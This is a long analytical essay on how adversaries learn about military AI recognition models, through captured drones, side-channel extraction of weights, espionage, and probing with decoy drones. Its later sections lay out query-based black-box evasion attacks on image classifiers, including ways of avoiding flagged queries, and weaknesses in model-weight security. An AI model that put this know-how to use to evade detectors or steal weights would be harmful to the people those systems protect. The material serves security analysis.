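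Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, describes the Hornet more plainly in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He says the drone flies to a road marked on its map, turns along it and searches for the types of object in its database. This is plausible, but someone who had only watched Hornets hunt trucks could have guessed it. None of these accounts is good evidence that Russia has a working copy of the Hornet's model.

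### Encryption, secure boot and erasure

The makers of the Molniya could have encrypted its stored data, which Jetson modules support. A removed drive would then be unreadable without the key. But a drone that flies without a pilot or a radio link has to unlock its own data when it starts, so the key usually sits in a protected part of the same computer. If that computer still works, it may unlock the data for whoever switches it on.

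Secure boot stops a captor from loading a program that copies out the unlocked weights, because the chip runs only start-up software that carries the maker's digital signature. He can still run the original software, put pictures in front of the camera and record how the drone reacts. He would no longer be a white-box attacker, but he could make the queries that the commander beside the supply road cannot, and with enough of them he could train a surrogate model.

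Designers can try to make a weapon erase its secrets before an enemy recovers it. A crew can load the decryption key just before launch into memory that goes blank without power, so a crash that tears out the battery also erases the key. Designers can also add sensors that wipe the key on impact or when somebody opens the casing. But the most useful wrecks come from weapons in which something has already failed. A drone that glides down intact, as the Geran-3 did, may never trigger an impact sensor. A drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to wipe itself. An oversensitive trigger could erase the model in flight, and loading keys adds work for launch crews.

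The US Department of Defense calls such measures anti-tamper. Its policy requires weapons programme managers to identify the technology that would help an enemy most and to design in protection that prevents or delays its extraction. Delay is a realistic goal because it is still possible after the enemy gets the equipment. Anti-tamper adds cost, weight and testing, which are easier to accept on a fighter aircraft than on a drone. CSIS puts the original price of a Molniya drone at about $300, so a protective part costing $100 would add a third. Encryption and secure boot need no extra parts, but somebody still has to manage the keys for thousands of drones a month.

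One cheap protection seen in Ukraine is to scratch the markings off parts. Researchers showed The Kyiv Independent antenna chips whose markings the Russians had removed, apparently to hide who supplied them. The researchers said they could still identify such parts, but that doing so could take scarce time and special equipment instead of a glance.

### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and the calculation gives off faint electromagnetic signals. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights from two Jetson models by recording these signals. They exploited the fact that a network computes each weighted sum in steps:

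s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input that the attacker knows, w_j is the weight he wants, and s_j is the running total. A 16-bit weight has about 35,000 plausible values. The attacker predicts how the signal would vary from input to input for each value and compares the predictions with millions of recordings. The value that matches best is the weight. He can then calculate the new total and go on to the next weight.

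Recording took ten days on the older Jetson Nano, and preparing the data took another one or two. The search then took about six minutes per weight. Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a well-known image-recognition network. On the newer Orin Nano, which belongs to the same family as the modules in the Russian drones, recording took a day, but they recovered only 316 parameters, all from the first layer.

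At six minutes per weight, extracting a whole network of five million weights would take one computer about 57 years, or a thousand computers about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say full extraction is beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. That estimate fits the older chip better than the Orin Nano, where each step in the deeper layers mixes four 8-bit weights, so the attacker has to search about 4.3 billion combinations at a time instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues proposed inputs that would cancel three of the four weights, but had not shown that this works in deeper layers.

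The attack also requires a working module, knowledge of the architecture and known inputs. The researchers supplied the inputs themselves. A captor who can only show pictures to a locked drone's camera would not know exactly which numbers reached the network. If he can run millions of pictures through the network and see its outputs, training a surrogate would probably be easier than measuring emissions.

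*BarraCUDA* is therefore evidence that hardware protection has limits, but weaker evidence that armies will use this method. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, also cites it as proof that commercial, closed-source graphics processors are vulnerable. Shielding the chip, adding electrical noise or shuffling the order of the multiplications would make the attack harder, although shuffling could slow a system that has to react in real time. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but the maker of an attack drone cannot do that.

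### Does the knowledge arrive in time?

The Ukrainian researchers told The Kyiv Independent that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify a weapon again after two or three. At that pace, Russia has time to modify the weapon one to three more times before Ukraine can counter the first change.

Three cases from the wrecks give a rough check on these estimates.

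| What investigators found | When they found it | What happened next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U with a mobile-phone modem | June–July 2025 | V2Us without a modem, October–November 2025 | 3–5 months |
| Geran-3 with a jet engine, camera and relay radio | 2025 | Attacks with such drones in large numbers, summer 2026 | About half a year |
| Molniya with an AI module | February 2026 | Deadly strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | 5 months |

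The V2U is the discouraging case for Ukraine. Its modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company, so Ukraine could have looked for a way to cut off or trace the connection. But if that work had begun in June, it would have finished between October and December, about when the modem disappeared.

In the other two cases, a defender who started work as soon as the first wreck was found might have been ready. But it is hard to know which discoveries deserve that effort. When Beskrestnov found the Molniya's module, he said he did not yet understand its function, according to Lenta.ru. In September 2026 the researchers had the same problem with a magnetic sensor from a Geran. It might help the drone navigate when Ukraine jams its satellite signal, or it might be an experiment that Russia abandons.

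The estimates of four to six months and two to three months are for drones in general and may not apply to recognition models. An enemy can hang plastic sheets around a tank much faster than it can build an interceptor that can catch a jet. But a force can also replace a model quickly, by copying a new file onto the same computer. The next wreck would look identical from outside, so investigators who did not read its storage might not notice the change.

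Language models can speed up some of this work by explaining program code taken from a captured computer, suggesting what unfamiliar functions do and writing scripts to unpack odd file formats. They could help most with custom software such as the V2U's. They would save little time on a model stored without encryption in a common format, since an engineer who works with object detectors could have it running within hours. Extracting data from a locked chip still requires a laboratory. The Ukrainian researchers say that reconstructing Russian technology can take months or years because they lack equipment, resources and expertise, and because manufacturers often refuse to share information about their parts. A language model can supply some of the missing expertise.

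Suppose a countermeasure takes five months to develop, including two months to understand the software. If AI tools cut those two months to two weeks, the countermeasure would still take three and a half months, longer than Russia needs for its next modification. Russian developers can also use similar tools to write that modification faster.

### What an old model is still worth

These delays matter less if knowledge of the old version also works against the new one. Suppose an enemy needs C months to turn a captured model into a disguise, and its owner replaces the model before then. The disguise never meets the model he designed it for. If it hides a share b of his trucks from each later version, his gain over T months is

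b · (T − C)

If b is 30 per cent, C is five months and T is twelve months, the enemy hides 30 per cent of his trucks for seven months. Frequently replacing the model therefore protects its owner only if each replacement lowers b. Removing the V2U's modem made the drone much harder to jam, but would not have changed b if the recognition network stayed the same.

How much b falls depends on how the new model differs from the captured one. If its makers retrain the same architecture on the same images, the captured model may be almost as useful to an attacker as the new one would be. In RAND's experiment, an attacker who trained his own copy did nearly as much damage as one with the real weights. In the TNO tests, a change of sensor weakened the attack far more. Most wartime updates probably fall between these two cases, with the same camera, much the same network and some new pictures. Neither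 experiment tested successive versions of one military model.

New training pictures would help the owner most if they showed the enemy's disguises. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system that retrains military drones' recognition networks only on images from the user's own aircraft and has a version for units in the field. If units retrained separately, their models would become less alike, and a wreck from one unit would reveal less about the others' models. It is unclear how many units have Mushtra-E, and by August 2025 industry observers expected its maker, Kronshtadt, to go bankrupt.

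The list of target types is likely to stay useful longest, because it changes only when the attacker wants to hit something else. If Russia's drones still target propane tanks next year, decoy tanks placed away from people could attract them even if the model's weights have changed, until Russian developers notice and train the model to recognize the decoys.

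## What do spies and insiders reveal?

An enemy who recovers a wreck gets only what was on board. The makers' training pictures, test results and plans for the next version stay in offices, so getting them takes a spy, a hacker or a careless employee. Suppose the commander beside the supply road could have one kind of file stolen from the makers of the patrol drone: design documents, training data, the model's weights, or reports of tests in which the model failed.

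Design documents are probably the easiest to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, points out that an engineer can memorize a network's architecture and that many colleagues need to know it. The commander would still have to train a surrogate to find out which disguises work, and knowing the architecture added only 3 points to the damage in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Documents that also gave the drone's usual height and camera angle would help him more, because he could design a pattern for that view.

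Training data would let the enemy train the surrogate on pictures from the right camera. In the TNO tests, patterns designed for the wrong kind of picture did less than half the damage. He could also look for gaps in the data. If it has no pictures of trucks under tarpaulins, the model probably handles tarpaulins badly. With the weights, he could test that guess on a computer, though not outdoors.

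An enemy commander with a stolen test report would not have to guess what the drone's model misses. The testers flew the real drone over trucks whose positions they knew and recorded which ones the model failed to detect. The commander would get the results of hundreds of queries that he cannot make from the roadside, and he would need no engineers to use them. If the model misses trucks loaded with hay at dusk, he can load his trucks with hay and move them at dusk. The test report is therefore probably the best thing to steal, unless the makers fix the weaknesses it lists before he can act. They can retrain the model on pictures of hay, but retraining won't fix weaknesses that come from the camera or the flying height.

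### Radar files from Moscow

The strongest evidence that stolen test results are valuable comes from Cold War radar. Adolf Tolkachev, a systems designer at a Moscow research institute, passed secrets to the CIA for more than seven years. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) recounts the case from the agency's files. Tolkachev supplied formulas, diagrams and specifications for aircraft radars and missiles, in hundreds of pages of notes and hundreds of rolls of film. He also supplied the results of tests of new radars' performance and fighter radars' resistance to jamming. In an internal memorandum of April 1980, the CIA called the jamming data unique. The United States had sought such data for years but could not collect it with satellites or other remote sensors.

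By December 1979, Tolkachev's files had led the US Air Force to completely reverse its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters. Military analysts said his first deliveries had saved them up to five years of research. Another CIA memorandum estimated that his information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets found him out, because they would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements. A Pentagon task force was still working through the material around 1990, five years after his arrest. These estimates come from the people who ran him or used his reports, and no war has tested them.

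Tolkachev's institute nearly stopped his spying by accident. In December 1979 it began keeping the building pass of anyone who borrowed a secret document, so he could no longer take papers home at lunch to photograph. The women who made up most of the staff complained that they could not go out to shop, and the institute dropped the rule two months later. In June 1980 he handed over almost 200 rolls of film, his largest delivery.

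In April 1983, security officers asked for the names of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had described the system to the CIA a month earlier. He burned his spying equipment at his country house and began carrying a poison pill, but nobody came for him. The library's records would not have helped the investigators much, because two years earlier he had replaced the card listing his borrowings with a forged one that left out the incriminating entries.

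The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, betrayed him. The Soviets therefore learned of the theft from an American traitor, after their own controls had missed it for years.

### A manual that stayed accurate

Early in 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA employee, sold Soviet agents in Athens a top-secret manual for the KH-11 spy satellite for $3,000. *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) reported that the Soviets had thought the KH-11 carried no cameras and had hidden nothing from it for more than a year. After the sale they moved some weapons out of view when it passed overhead, although American officials could not be sure that the manual was the only reason. The Soviets could easily move mobile missiles and bombers, but not intercontinental missiles or submarines under construction.

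The most valuable secret about a surveillance system like this one was that it took pictures. An attack drone's function is not secret, because its victims know what it does.

The United States found out within about five months only because Kampiles talked. According to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for Americans with security clearances, he wanted to become a double agent and wrote to a friend at the CIA that he had tricked the Soviets out of money. The friend did not hand over the letter until late July.

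The Americans could not undo the theft even after they learned of it. *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* (Lardner, 1985) reports that a prosecutor acknowledged the stolen manual still described the KH-11 accurately more than seven years after its sale. He was speaking at the trial of a naval analyst who had leaked three of the satellite's photographs to a magazine.

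At the same trial Richard Hineman, a deputy director of the CIA, testified that the Soviets could not be certain of the satellite's real abilities without confirming evidence such as the photographs. The manual predated the satellite's first operations, so it described the performance its designers hoped for. Hineman was a prosecution witness with a reason to stress the harm the photographs did, and he conceded that other published KH-11 pictures could have confirmed much the same. But his reasoning also applies to a recognition model. An enemy might read in the specification that the model can find trucks at 3 kilometres, and learn only from a test report that it manages 2.

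### Files from Google

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes how Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. In December 2023, he copied the material to his own computer, and he left the company less than two weeks later.

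Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document claiming that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card so that he would seem to be at his desk. Neither account describes anyone building a working system from the files.

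A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew the Chinese government would benefit, and in September sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is better evidence about how long an insider can keep copying files than about how useful design documents are to an enemy, because a supercomputer's blueprints would not help a commander hide trucks.

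### How well could anyone protect the weights?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are forms of hacking, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, picking up a computer's stray signals, and armed break-in. It then defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

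| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logs of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
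| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND wrote about large language models, whose weights fill terabytes, and assumed that this size makes copying easier to notice or prevent. The patrol drone's model is too small for that to help. A network with five million 16-bit weights takes up 10 megabytes, which an insider could send as an email attachment. An attack drone that carries its weights also fails the level 2 requirement in flight, so the levels mainly suit models that run on a server far from the front.

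*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the know-how behind AI models. Its researchers found 44 ways to steal this know-how and consider it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit human lapses, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference. According to the study's summary, most leading AI developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels, but levels 1 and 2 do not cover insiders.

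Defence ministries have more practice with the higher levels. RAND's level 5 requires, among other things, protection equivalent to what the American government demands for its most closely held intelligence. But a junior employee managed to take the top-secret KH-11 manual out of the building. RAND also names American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

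### A 5 per cent chance each year

Small yearly risks add up over the life of a weapon. If p is the chance that a design leaks in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it is still secret after n years is

S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a design has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, its chance of staying secret for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Twenty years is a reasonable service life for a missile or a type of satellite. A drone's model may serve for only a year, so at the same rate it would have a 95 per cent chance of staying secret, although the enemy's recovery of wrecks would lower that chance.

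The value of p depends heavily on how many people have access. If fifty people can copy a file and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, p is about 5 per cent. With a thousand people, it is 63 per cent. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

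Nobody knows the true value of p for military designs. Suppose a ministry has run ten secret programmes for ten years each and knows of two leaks. It would estimate a leak rate of 2 per cent a year, which gives a 67 per cent chance of keeping a secret for twenty years. If it has discovered only two of every five leaks, the true rate is 5 per cent and the chance falls to 36 per cent. The ministry cannot count the leaks it missed. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

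Known thefts often came to light by luck. Kampiles boasted in a letter, a dismissed CIA officer exposed Tolkachev, and the ex-wife of John Walker, who sold the Soviets cipher keys, reported him to the FBI. Spies who kept quiet and whom nobody reported are missing from the record. Thefts are also not independent of one another, although the formula assumes they are. Tolkachev borrowed documents from other institutes as well as his own, so one man exposed several designs.

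A force that plans to replace its model after a theft must learn of the theft in time. Suppose that it learns of every theft, but only after seven years, roughly as long as Tolkachev spied. At a 5 per cent yearly rate, there is a 30 per cent chance that the design leaks within the first seven years, and the force cannot find out during that period. After twenty years, there is still a 15 per cent chance that an enemy has the design without the force knowing. The spare models that Zhang and colleagues tested would go unused until the force found out. Replacing models on a fixed schedule, as armies replace cipher keys, avoids this problem, though it reduces accuracy or takes retraining time even when nobody has stolen anything.

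A force could also try to detect thefts sooner. RAND's level 3 includes decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. A false test report could serve a similar purpose if it described a weakness that the model does not have, such as missing trucks that carry hay at dusk. If enemy trucks then began to carry hay at dusk, the force would suspect a leak, though the drivers might have another reason, such as moving fodder.

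## What can an enemy learn by probing?

An enemy with no wreck to study and no spy can still learn by sending something towards a defended place and watching what happens. Each feint, decoy or incursion is a query. A radar may switch on, somebody may shoot, or nothing may happen. A radar has to transmit to see, so a prober with the right receiver can record its signal, including the frequency and direction. A shot gives him little more than a label, because it reveals only that the defenders took his decoy for a target. If nothing happens, he has to guess why, as the commander does when a disguised truck gets down the supply road.

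### Drones sent to be shot down

On 24 July 1965 an SA-2, a Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile, shot down an American fighter over North Vietnam. According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, the missile's radar gave some warning by doubling its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and a guidance signal followed no more than 4 seconds after launch. The Americans also wanted to record the signal of the fuze that set off the warhead near its target. That signal existed only in the last moments of an attack, so a receiver had to be under fire to pick it up.

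The Air Force used small drones, each carrying an amplifier that made the drone's radar echo resemble a U-2 spy plane's and a receiver that relayed what it picked up to a crewed aircraft farther away. The table follows the account of the flights in The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers*.

| Flight | What happened | What came back |
|---|---|---|
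| 20 August 1965 | Gunners shot the drone down | Nothing |
| 31 August 1965 | Gunners shot the drone down, and the relay aircraft's equipment failed | Nothing |
| 16 October 1965 | The amplifier and sensors failed, and nobody fired | Nothing |
| 20 October 1965 | The North Vietnamese destroyed the drone | Some signals and a photograph of the missile |
| 6 November 1965 | The North Vietnamese destroyed the drone | Some signals |
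| 13 February 1966 | A missile destroyed the drone | The fuze signal |

On 16 October, the drone flew a loop over North Vietnam without its amplifier and parachuted to a safe recovery. An employee of its maker thought it no longer looked worth a missile. Unless a probe resembles a real target, its sender can't learn how the defenders treat real ones from their failure to fire.

Six flights in six months produced one result of lasting value, a recording of a missile's signal. That was enough because every SA-2 battery fired that missile. Three months later, a company that had received the recording began installing receivers on Navy fighters to warn crews of the missile's signals.

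Accounts of these flights differ. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, calls the operation United Effort and reports that the February drone detected the command signal to the missile, not the fuze. Nalty describes drones that did get radars to transmit on 31 August 1965. American aircraft worked out three positions, each accurate to within 2 nautical miles, but four fighters sent to the area found no battery. Even the quickest response took three hours, long enough for a battery to leave. Information about a battery's signals was therefore still useful months later, while its location was of little use by the time anyone could act on it.

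### The Bekaa Valley

When Israel sent drones against Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982, it wanted to destroy the radars immediately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) relies largely on David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force and ran the battle. The magazine cites other accounts that Israeli drones had tested the batteries' radar and radio frequencies before the war. On the morning of the attack, drones with video cameras tracked every battery, including five that had just moved into the valley.

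When the Israeli aircraft set out, Syria ordered its fighters to land. Ivry believes its commanders wanted a clear field of fire. Israel sent drones ahead of the strike force to get Syrian crews to switch on their radars, and F-4 fighters then fired missiles that homed in on the signals. The magazine reports that Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* puts the number at 15 and notes that details remain classified.

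It is hard to separate what the probing contributed from what the cameras contributed, since Ivry already knew where the batteries were. Jamming the Syrians' signals helped his pilots, but he had to limit it because he could not listen to a signal while jamming it.

### Thousands of drones a month

Russia sends far more drones at Ukraine. Since at least late July 2024, it has mixed cheap decoys called Gerbera and Parody with its armed Shahed-type drones, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The totals below come from Ukrainian air force reports, which outsiders cannot easily check. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*, the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the news agency AFP compiled them, AFP in The Moscow Times' *Russia Fired Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in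 April* (2026).

| Month | Long-range drones launched | Share that were decoys | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Almost 6,300 | – | Kyiv Dialogue |
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | – | Kyiv Dialogue |
| November 2025 | 5,444 | 38% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | – | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | About 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
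| March 2026 | About 6,450 | – | AFP |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | – | AFP |

Militarnyi's *OSINT* forecast more than 7,000 launches for May 2026. By July Russia was sending fewer drones.

Most of these decoys are meant to use up Ukrainian ammunition and attention. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* quotes the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat as saying that some can carry explosives, so gunners cannot safely ignore them. But Russia also fits some of its drones with reconnaissance equipment, according to Militarnyi. A drone that transmits until defenders shoot it down reveals roughly where they are and what they choose to shoot at.

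How much Russia learns this way is not public, and the evidence from interception rates is mixed. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) reported that Ukrainian guns were becoming less effective as Russian tactics changed. But Ukraine's reported interception rate then rose from 81 per cent in December 2025 to 90.1 per cent in June 2026, while Russia launched more than 22,000 drones from January to April. The rate fell to 86.8 per cent in July, which Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung attributes mainly to faster types of drone. Ukraine also sees every Russian probe, and may have learned more from them than Russia did.

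On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, many of them apparently unarmed decoys. Polish and allied aircraft shot down three or four. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied that it had planned to attack targets there. Whatever the intent, anyone could learn from the news which allies' aircraft took off, which airports closed and how many drones got through. Russia may have been more interested in the political reaction than in the radar coverage.

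### A satellite photograph and a border fence

A prober usually gets much less feedback from surveillance systems than from weapons, but the systems' owners can still reveal what they detect. In late 1995 American satellites detected India preparing a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with photographs, and India held off. But the protest also let the Indians work out what had revealed their preparations.

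When India prepared for a nuclear test again in 1998, its engineers worked mostly at night and put their machines back in the same places before morning. The first explosions, on 11 May, surprised Washington, both because of this concealment and because American analysts had assumed that India's new government would not risk the consequences of a test.

India needed only one query because the answer came with an explanation, as in the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review. Its engineers learned more from a photograph than they would have from a bare refusal to accept India's denials.

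Israel's fence around Gaza, which it completed in 2021, had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Crowds had been gathering at the border and attacking the fence since 2018, and anyone on the Gaza side could see where Israeli troops appeared and how long they took to arrive. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and the remote-controlled guns, and its fighters broke through in dozens of places.

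Hamas could blind the sensors, so it did not need to fool their recognition software. Outsiders cannot say how much of Hamas's knowledge came from testing the fence and how much from observation or informers. Soldiers who watched the camera screens later said they had reported militants rehearsing nearby for months and that their superiors had dismissed the warnings. Repeated activity that leads to no attack can therefore help a prober even if he learns nothing from it, because defenders stop expecting one.

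### How many answers does a prober need?

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran five published attacks against a network that labels photographs and counted their queries. The attacker sees only the label and needs neither the weights nor a surrogate model. He changes the image a little, checks the new label, and uses it to choose the next change. The earliest such attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries.

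To turn queries into time, divide by the number of useful answers a prober gets each month:

months needed = queries needed / (probes per month × share whose outcome is visible)

Suppose an enemy sends 5,000 probes a month and sees the outcome of one in five, which gives him 1,000 answers a month. An attack that needs 10,000 answered queries would take him ten months, and one that needs 500 would take half a month. The table applies this rate to the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured.

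| Attack | What the limit applies to | Median queries | Queries the model flagged | Months at 1,000 answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | The whole image | 9,731 | 4,975 | 9.7 |
| Boundary | The whole image | 4,555 | 3,843 | 4.6 |
| Sign-OPT | The whole image | 2,873 | 1,528 | 2.9 |
| HopSkipJump | The whole image | 1,752 | 953 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump | Each pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 3.6 |
| RayS | Each pixel | 328 | 244 | 0.3 |

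The Ukrainian researchers who take Russian weapons apart expect a modified version every two or three months. At that pace, an owner would replace his model three to five times while a prober collected 10,000 answers. The early answers would still have some value, but they would describe models no longer in use. A prober who needs only 500 answers would finish long before the first replacement. How well frequent replacement protects a model therefore depends largely on how many queries the attack needs, and the best published attack needs about a thirtieth as many as the worst.

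Copying a whole model takes far more queries. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that needed 2.5 million queries to build a copy with 81 per cent accuracy on tiny photographs, even though each answer included the gradient. At 1,000 answers a month, that would take more than 200 years.

The 5,000 probes in the example are close to Russia's monthly launches, but the assumption that Russia sees the result of one in five is only an illustration. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* put the share of drones that hit something at close to 20 per cent. This differs from the share of results Russia sees, because Russia may miss the result of a hit and may learn something when a drone's signal stops. Most launches are not experiments. If only the decoys counted, about 2,000 a month, 10,000 queries would take 25 months at one visible result in five. The probes also meet many different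 radars, gun crews and interceptors, so only a fraction of them test any one system.

Field answers are also less reliable than the labels in these experiments. If one answer in five is wrong, a prober can repeat each query five times and accept the majority answer, but this takes fifty months instead of ten and still leaves about 6 per cent of his conclusions wrong. The query counts are also for hiding a single digital picture, so they understate the work of computing a pattern for a real truck, although simple tricks such as tarpaulins may need only a handful of tries.

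### When a query raises the alarm

A query that fails can cost much more than one that succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the model gives it the label the attacker wants to avoid, as when a website's filter recognises a forbidden picture and the site suspends the account. They write the total cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the basic cost of each, Q_flagged the number the model flags, and c_flagged the extra cost of each flagged query. In every attack tested, the model flagged at least half the queries.

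Suppose the commander beside the supply road spends $100 on each trip and loses a $50,000 truck whenever the drone's model recognises one. The cheapest attack in the table would cost him about $12.2 million, including the 244 trucks he would lose. With $500 dummy trucks, the same attack would cost about $155,000. This is one reason to probe with decoys, provided they look real enough to the camera.

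An attacker can also choose queries that raise fewer alarms. Suppose full netting hides the truck, a bare truck is always seen, and the commander wants to know, to within 1 per cent, how little netting he can use. If he halves the range of possible amounts on each trip, he needs about seven trips, and the drone recognises the truck on roughly half of them. If he starts with full netting and removes 1 per cent per trip, the drone recognises the truck only once, but he may need as many as 100 trips.

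Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to make this trade, and cut flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. But one redesigned attack cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They think such an attack is worthwhile only where an alarm is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. They calculate that an attacker on the social network X, whose account survives perhaps ten violations, would lose it after about 20 posts with an ordinary attack. An attack designed only to avoid alarms could need a million harmless posts, which would take about 400 accounts at the site's daily limit. Their method chooses each test by weighing the harm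 of an alarm to the attacker against that of an unflagged query. If an alarm is nine times as bad as an unnoticed trip, the commander would first try 90 per cent netting, not 50. In some settings, the method cut the weighted total of alarms and unflagged queries by up to 40 per cent.

These methods work better against a website's image filter than against a detector watching a road. An attacker who sees his picture appear on the website knows that it passed the filter, but a commander whose truck arrives safely can't be sure that the detector missed it. Alarms are much more reliable evidence, but a cautious attack tries to avoid them and relies on the quiet trips instead.

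### Starving the prober of answers

A defender can slow a prober by hiding outcomes. If the share of outcomes the prober can see falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the ten months become a hundred. If the prober sends 5,000 probes a month and needs only 500 visible outcomes, the defender must keep that share below about 3 per cent to hold out for three months.

North Vietnamese radar crews limited their responses to American aircraft because the American Shrike missile homed on radar transmissions. Nalty reports that they cut their transmission time from 10 or 12 minutes to 3 or less, and let other radars or ground observers follow the aircraft until the last moment. They also learned to recognise the four-plane teams that hunted radars, and stayed silent while those teams were near. Of the first 107 Shrikes, launched between April and July 1966, American analysts could confirm one hit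 and judged 38 more probable.

Keeping radars silent weakened the defense. A crew that shut its radar down in the middle of an attack lost control of its own missile. From April to June 1968 the Americans fired 35 Shrikes that did no discernible damage, but the radar crews transmitted so briefly and irregularly that they had more trouble seeing through American jamming. Forces can also keep a radar's war reserve mode off the air in peacetime, which weakens the defense less because nobody is attacking yet.

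Holding fire against drones would do even more harm. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 3,065 armed drones among that month's launches. If Ukraine had ignored one drone in ten at random to confuse Russia, it would have let through about 307 armed drones. At the month's interception rate of 81 per cent, it would otherwise have stopped about 250 of them. Russia would have received a few more misleading results from its probes, and could have corrected for them by sending more drones.

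The patrol drone over the supply road can hide its detections more easily, because its operator can delay the strike on a truck to conceal which camera found it. However, the truck may unload or disappear into a town before the strike. An attack drone can't delay its strike in this way.

Defenders can also mislead an enemy who probes. After the first SA-2 success in July 1965, the Americans planned to bomb the batteries responsible. The National Interest reports that the Soviet commander moved his launchers, put dummies in their place and surrounded them with 120 anti-aircraft guns. The Americans lost six F-105 fighter-bombers and a reconnaissance plane in the raid three days later. Nalty counts six aircraft lost and is less certain about the trap, noting only that photographs suggested one site might have been a decoy.

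## How much of a military AI system is already public?

An enemy commander who learns little from the roadside can still buy or download much of what the drone's makers used. Makers of small drones typically buy a small computer, install free software on it, download a neural network that already recognises everyday objects, and train it further on pictures of military vehicles. The commander's engineers can do the same. The table lists the main parts of a drone like the one over the supply road.

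| Part | Typical source | What an enemy can get |
|---|---|---|
| Computer board | A commercial module | The same board, from a shop or reseller |
| Operating software | Linux and the board maker's free tools | An identical copy |
| Detection network | A YOLO-type object detector | The architecture and the training code |
| Pretrained weights | A free download | An identical copy |
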